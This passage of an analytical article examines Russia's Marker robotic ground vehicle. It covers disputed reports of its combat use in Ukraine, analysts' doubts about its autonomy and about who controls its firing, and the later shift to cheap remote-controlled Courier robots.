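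Trees are a bigger problem at long range because the drone views distant ground at a very shallow angle. A row of trees 15 m high hides about 550 m of ground behind it when it is 5 km from the drone, and more than 1.5 km when it is 15 km away. Much of the Donbas is farmland divided by rows of trees, where crews like to hide their vehicles. The claim of 15 to 20 km is therefore reasonable for spotting a column on an open road in clear weather, but not for finding every tank within that distance.

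Bendett still found this role the more plausible of the two. He wrote that the Russian army had long complained that it could not see well enough 10 to 20 km ahead, and that the tethered drone would help with this. The robot could stay behind a wall while the drone looked over it, and could scout without ever facing a tank. To attack a tank, it would need the tank in view, and the tank's crew might then see it too. Scouting would also place lower demands on the software, because a mistaken identification would waste someone's time rather than a missile.

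The plan hardly needs a Marker, because a truck can carry a tethered drone and both armies were already scouting with cheap commercial quadcopters. The robot would be worth its cost only where the drone had to launch from a place too dangerous for a crew.

### After the arrival

Rogozin's promises produced few visible results. In May 2023 Dudorov was still describing the missile work as fine-tuning, and his claims that August were about a shooting exercise, not combat. Bendett searched Russian state media and the pro-Russian Telegram channels that had advertised the Marker's arrival, but as of May 2024 he had found no follow-up to either the anti-tank or the reconnaissance test.

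This silence is fairly strong evidence against a success, because the same channels report on the war every day and Rogozin had every reason to publish a video of a burning Leopard. But Bendett allowed that tests could have taken place in relative secrecy, probably in a controlled setting. He also suggested that the plan may have been dropped because small FPV drones, flown by an operator who sees through the drone's camera, became far more common during 2023. A vehicle as large as the Marker would have been an easy target for them.

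### The robots at Berdychi

One report does place Markers in combat. On 29 March 2024, a still from a Ukrainian drone appeared on social media, showing two Russian ground robots with AGS-17 automatic grenade launchers. A video released the next day showed FPV drones disabling both. The Atlas News called it the first recorded case of Russian forces using armed ground robots in combat, and said nobody knew the robots' name when the picture came out. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research organisation, located footage from those two days in south-eastern Berdychi, a village north-west of Avdiivka.

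Army Recognition, citing the Polish research centre OSW, identified the robots as Markers. Bendett identifies the robots in the footage of 29 March as Couriers, a smaller and cheaper Russian model. Inside Unmanned Systems' *War of the Robots* also calls them Couriers and counts six in the attack.

The second identification is much more likely. If there were six robots, they outnumbered all the Markers known to exist. Militarnyi's *47th Brigade Demonstrates Destruction of Russian Unmanned Combat Ground Vehicles* describes a triangular front, a grenade launcher on top, anti-tank mines along the sides and a ramp at the back for dropping them. None of these features appears in descriptions of the Marker, whose turret has a sight in the middle and a weapon mount on either side. In October 2025 Ukrainian troops destroyed another robot armed with an AGS-17, and the 7th Rapid Response Corps' *Pokrovsk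 Defenders Destroy Enemy Combat UGV* identifies it as a Courier.

The only evidence that the robots were Markers is that the Marker can carry an automatic grenade launcher, as can several other Russian robots. Army Recognition's item was also careless, giving the calibre of the AGS-17 as 40 mm when it is 30 mm. Even if the robots had been Markers, the episode would not have helped Rogozin's case, because they were attacking infantry positions rather than tanks, and each had a coil of cable, from which Militarnyi inferred that operators might be controlling them through optical fibre.

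### Production plans and later sightings

Test footage of the missile-armed Marker circulated in January 2025, alongside a Russian commentator's report that serial production was planned. Army Recognition's *Russia to Begin Serial Production of Marker Land Robot* repeated that production was coming but gave no order, quantity or date, so it adds no independent support to the commentator's claim.

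StateWatch, a Ukrainian analytical centre that had counted at least 20 types of Russian ground robot in combat use, made a stronger claim in May 2026. According to UNITED24 Media, StateWatch found that the Marker and three other robots once shown as demonstrators were now "being used in operational roles on the front line". This contradicts the view that the Marker never got beyond trials. But the statement covers four machines together, and confirming it for the Marker would require a date, a place or a picture. It could even stem from the mistaken identification at Berdychi. StateWatch lists the main tasks of such robots as carrying supplies, evacuating the wounded, reconnaissance and fire support.

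*Железные пехотинцы* ("Iron Infantrymen"), a 2026 article in the Russian government's newspaper Российская газета, reports that ground robots perform up to 90% of supply tasks on some parts of the front. Operators watch a live camera picture and steer by optical fibre, radio or mobile phone network. If the link fails, the newer machines can drive back on their own or continue along a preset route.

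## Where developers and analysts part on its autonomy

The Marker's developers wanted to make the remote operator almost unnecessary, and analysts doubt that they managed it anywhere but on a test range.

Much of this doubt comes from Samuel Bendett of CNA. He wrote the Modern War Institute's *Bureaucrat's Gambit*, the February 2023 article on the Marker's arrival in Ukraine, and co-wrote the Chatham House chapter on Russian military robots. Most press reports on the Marker also rely on his judgement. Two studies from February 2021 are largely independent of him: the Estonian study by Allik and colleagues, and *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021), a survey of Russian military writing for the US research organisation MITRE.

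### From the test range to the battlefield

On its project page, translated by Allik and colleagues, the Advanced Research Foundation said it aimed to have robots do more by themselves, "with a gradual decrease in operator involvement", until the technology was ready for use in real conditions. Thomas, citing a 2020 interview with the foundation's deputy head, Vitaly Davydov, describes a robot "designed to be fully autonomous". The operator would only point out the target, and the robot would choose its route and weapon.

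Thomas concluded that full autonomy "appears to be a goal but not a current capability" of Russian robots. Allik and colleagues called the Marker's design "quite rudimentary" and thought it unlikely that Russian artificial intelligence would be good enough for autonomous ground robots in the near future. Both judgements predate the 100 km drive and the group drive that the developers reported later in 2021, so they may underrate how well the Marker later drove.

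Bendett knew about the later trials and still had doubts. He told Popular Science that even the forest drive in late 2021 took place in a "rather controlled environment". He told Hauptman that the Donbas is "saturated with weapons and countermeasures". He allowed that there might have been classified tests.

In a controlled trial, nobody is trying to stop the vehicle. The team picks the route and the day, and can halt the run if something goes wrong. A good result is evidence that the software can cope with trees, slopes and snow. In battle, the vehicle must also contend with an enemy that lays mines, jams signals and hunts it with drones.

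Getting stuck is also more dangerous near the front, where a robot that stops in the open is an easy target, than on a test range, where a rescue only takes the team some time. In his 2024 survey, Bendett wrote that most of the fighting takes place within 10 to 15 km of the front line. If a robot's failures came at random and it needed help on average once every 100 km on a range, it would finish a 20 km round trip unaided about 82% of the time. If craters, wire and wreckage made it get stuck ten times as often, it would finish only about 14% of such trips unaided.

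Bendett also suggested that nobody had yet seen autonomous ground robots at work in Ukraine partly because it is hard to build training data for such a battlefield. Driving software of the Marker's kind learns from labelled pictures, which engineers would need to take from a vehicle's height in places where vehicles rarely survive long. Some dangers would not appear in the pictures. For example, a network can correctly label a track as hard ground when there is a mine under it. The enemy also keeps changing the battlefield, so pictures taken a month earlier may not include new obstacles.

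The safest route may also differ from the easiest one. Open ground is good for driving, so software trained only to find passable ground would tend to choose it, but drones can spot a vehicle most easily there.

The developers did work on some of these conditions. Bendett cites an August 2023 TASS report that they had enabled the Marker to navigate in fog and smoke. Their trials also support the claim that the Marker could keep driving without a radio link, though the trials did not test how long it would survive.

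RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) makes a similar point about ground robots in general, without discussing the Marker. It contrasts demonstrations in front of a camera with "crossing broken ground under fire". It adds that self-driving takes a lot of computing power. Putting the computers on board makes the robot more expensive, and putting them elsewhere means it needs a radio link again.

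A tougher trial could settle much of this dispute. An opposing team would choose the course, block parts of it and jam the signals, while outside observers counted how often a person had to step in. No public account describes such a trial of the Marker.

### Who would have decided to fire

When the Markers arrived in the Donbas, Bendett wrote for the Modern War Institute that it was unclear how much the robots would do by themselves. He considered all three levels of control possible: a human in the loop, a human on the loop, and remote control, which would help the robot cope with a complicated battlefield. With a human on the loop, he wrote, the Marker would select targets itself but the operator would have the "final say". It is not entirely clear what he meant, because an operator who must approve every attack is in the loop, not on it.

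No public source shows which arrangement anyone used, or whether the robots fired at anything in the Donbas. The accounts from the Russian side do not agree with one another:

| Date | Account | The person's part in firing |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The first video | A soldier picks the target with his rifle sight |
| 2020 | Davydov, in Thomas | An operator points out the target, and the robot chooses the weapon |
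| January 2023 | Rogozin | None mentioned: the robot detects and hits tanks automatically |
| August 2023 | www1.ru | An operator makes "a decision on the task" |

Bendett told Popular Science in January 2023 that remote control was likely, because operators would want to avoid losing the robots. This is plausible, since only five exist, but it is a guess about how operators would behave.

Thomas cites two Russian authors who wrote in 2019 that the army trusted only a human, working by remote control, with the decision to open fire from its armed robots in general. In the same year, however, specialists at a Defence Ministry research institute proposed giving robots systems that could decide on movement and the use of weapons. Thomas called this "a dangerous step".

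Allik and colleagues suspected that Russia would eventually give machines more autonomy than its official promise to keep a human in the loop allows. They argued that buildings block radio signals in cities and that Russian commanders want to fight faster than soldiers can react, both of which are reasons to let a machine fire without waiting for permission. They also pointed to Russia's disregard for civilian casualties in earlier wars. This forecast about Russian policy doesn't show how the Marker's engineers programmed the robot.

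Two later statements are less definite than they sound. In May 2021 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced mass production of robots that could fight autonomously, but according to Chatham House he did not name them, and experts debated which ones he meant. Army Recognition described the Marker as "controlled by neural networks" in its report on the fighting at Berdychi, but the robots there were probably Couriers.

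To see whether the software waited for a command before firing, an investigator would need the control log or a recording of the operator's screen. The log would also have to cover a period when the radio link was down. More video of the robot firing would not settle the question, because a missile launch looks the same from outside whether the operator or the software ordered it.

### Weapon or demonstration

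Analysts who doubted the Marker as a weapon had a precedent in the Uran-9, a larger robot with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles. The Russian military tried it in Syria in 2018. Chatham House lists failures in transport, communication, firing and the operators' awareness of the robot's surroundings. Hauptman reports that it often broke down, that it worked only within 300 to 500 metres of its operators, and that they sometimes lost control of it. Russian defence officials admitted that it was "not capable of performing the tasks assigned to it".

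The military bought the Uran-9 anyway and announced a unit of 20 to study how to use it. Hauptman adds that Russian state media reported its deployment to Ukraine, but Bendett found no sign of it there as of May 2024.

The comparison is only partly fair to the Marker, because several of the Uran-9's worst problems came from remote control, which the Marker's developers were trying to rely on less. But the Uran-9 had been tried in a war zone, which revealed faults that engineers could then work on. The Marker has had no known trial of that kind, so nobody outside the programme can say which faults it would have had.

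Bendett observes that Russia built all its pre-war ground robots in very small numbers, so only a few units could experiment with them. The army also had too little time before the invasion to work out how robots should fight alongside tanks and infantry. Even a Marker that performed perfectly would therefore have reached the front without established tactics.

The Defence Ministry regarded combat robots as expendable, according to Bendett, but had no clear public plan for losing them or retrieving damaged ones. He told Hauptman that in all the discussions among Russian military academics, "no one ever talked about" what happens when a robot is destroyed. That may be slightly overstated, since a list of future roles for ground robots, which Allik and colleagues take from a Russian military article, includes evacuating equipment damaged by enemy fire.

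The Insider's *Robots in arms*, a 2026 survey of ground robots on both sides, reports that Ukraine's 93rd Brigade fitted some of its robots with towing gear to bring back disabled ones. A three-ton Marker would be far harder to tow than the light robots now common at the front.

Several analysts therefore saw publicity as the reason for sending the Marker to Ukraine. Bendett told Hauptman that Russia had many similar projects and needed to field the technology "to show that it can do so". In his article for the Modern War Institute, he added that Ukraine was already using artificial intelligence in combat, which increased the pressure on Russia to display its own. The Popular Science article called the deployment "more of a stunt than battle-changing tool".

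*Release the Robot Hounds*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also described four Markers as unlikely to turn the war in Russia's favour, but it recommended that the United States and its allies respond by sending Ukraine their own ground robots. Allik and colleagues had warned in 2021 against dismissing Russian robots because of Moscow's "penchant for publicity stunts". A wish for publicity does not prove that a machine fails to work, since a working machine would attract better publicity.

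The lack of a combat record weakens Rogozin's case but counts much less against the developers' original purpose. A testbed can succeed without ever fighting if engineers use what they learn from it in later machines. Even a failed field test can be useful. Allik and colleagues argued that Russia's failed trials had given its military "extremely valuable insights" that many NATO members lacked.

The two claims therefore need different evidence. Footage with a confirmed date and place, or an order from the army, would support the case for the Marker as a weapon. Its success as a testbed depends on whether later robots use what its engineers developed.

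### What the war has favoured since

The Courier, a small tracked vehicle that began as a volunteer project, is the robot that spread through the Russian army. Boris Rozhin, a pro-Russian blogger, leads its development. Bendett reported Rozhin's price for the basic platform in 2024 as about one million roubles, or 11,000 dollars. The Platforma-M, an older robot that the Defence Ministry developed, reportedly cost six times as much, and larger designs cost even more.

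The price seems to have stayed about the same. The Insider compares the state's payment for a dead soldier, including the regional supplement, with the cost of 15 to 17 Courier chassis, which again works out at about a million roubles per chassis.

If a cheap robot is lost, the army can replace it. In May 2024, an officer asked Putin whether Russia could mass-produce robots like the Courier, and Putin said yes. By 2026, The Insider described the Courier as one of the most widespread ground robots in the Russian army, though the claim that thousands have been delivered comes from Russian propagandists.

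The Courier does little by itself. It has an antenna for remote control and a camera for its operator, and a Russian operator quoted by Janes in 2026 said it could carry up to 200 kg. Militär Aktuell's *Russian multi-purpose assault robots Kurier conquer the front line* reports that it most often carries supplies. A small truck takes it to a drop-off point, and an operator uses a tablet to drive it the rest of the way to the troops. The Marker's developers had been testing voice commands as an alternative to this kind of tablet.

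Armed versions exist, but their use is limited. Tarasov (2026), in *The Emerging Role of UGVs*, found no evidence that anyone had deployed large or medium-sized armed ground robots in current wars. The armed robots in use usually weigh less than a tonne and need people to operate and reload them. Trench Art's *One Robot Detonates, Another Fires Grenades* (2025) describes a reported attack by a Russian brigade using only robots in December 2025, but Bendett pointed out that no footage was public.

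Robots also carry only about 0.2% of the Russian army's supplies, according to Tarasov. Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia's growing combat ground robot fleet* gives the same figure, citing StateWatch. The true share is probably lower. Tarasov compares 12,000 tonnes delivered in 2025 with a total of 8 million tonnes in 2024, which is 0.15%, and the 12,000 tonnes include loads carried by all-terrain vehicles and aerial drones. The Russian government newspaper's figure of up to 90% is compatible with this, because it is the share of supply tasks on certain parts of the front, not of total tonnage.

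The weak point of these robots is their dependence on a link to an operator, which the Marker's developers had tried to remove. Russian units used to control many of their robots through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The Insider reports that the blocking of unregistered terminals in February 2026 forced most of them back to radio, and that robots then regularly lost their signal in low ground. Some operators had to stay close to the robot, which defeats the purpose of using one.

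A robot that could navigate by itself would suffer much less from losing its connection to an operator. Yet the remedies The Insider describes all keep a person connected: chains of signal repeaters, escort drones and fibre-optic cable. This suggests that Russia did not have self-driving technology it could install cheaply and in large numbers. It does not prove that the Marker's software failed, since the software may need sensors and computers that are too expensive for an expendable robot.

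Российская газета reports that newer robots can return alone or follow a preset route after losing the signal. These functions are much simpler than what the developers claimed for the Marker. To return, a robot can retrace positions it recorded on the way out, while the Marker was supposed to choose a new path through unfamiliar terrain.

No source traces these functions to the Marker. Allik and colleagues had already listed automatic return among the general requirements for Russian ground robots in 2021, so engineers had reason to develop it independently of the programme. The Insider links the Courier's development to experience with the Uran robots in Syria, while Bendett describes it as the work of Rozhin's volunteers.

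Bendett suggests one possible descendant, the BRG-1, a remote-controlled robot for transport and evacuation. Russian state media announced in 2023 that it might receive artificial intelligence. Bendett infers that this planned feature "likely builds on" experience with machine vision from the Marker.

The Advanced Research Foundation, which funded the Marker, also supports the development of new systems, according to a StateWatch finding reported in United24 Media's *Russia Floods Front Lines in Ukraine With 20 Types of Ground Robots*. It could have passed on the Marker's results, but common funding does not show that it did.

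Larger robots may return. Tarasov says small robots have no room for a medic and are easy to destroy, so medium-sized vehicles, including the Marker, are being developed to evacuate the wounded. He gives no date or place for such use, and elsewhere in the article he wrongly names Kalashnikov as the Marker's manufacturer.

In October 2026 the army showed Putin crewless combat vehicles based on the T-72 tank at the Chebarkul range, where soldiers had once operated the Marker, according to the state news site Vesti. The vehicles are close in size to what the Marker's developers had in mind when they spoke of scaling up their software to a tank. Vesti does not say how the vehicles are controlled or where their software came from. If Ukrainian troops captured one intact, engineers could compare its driving software with the methods the Marker's developers published.
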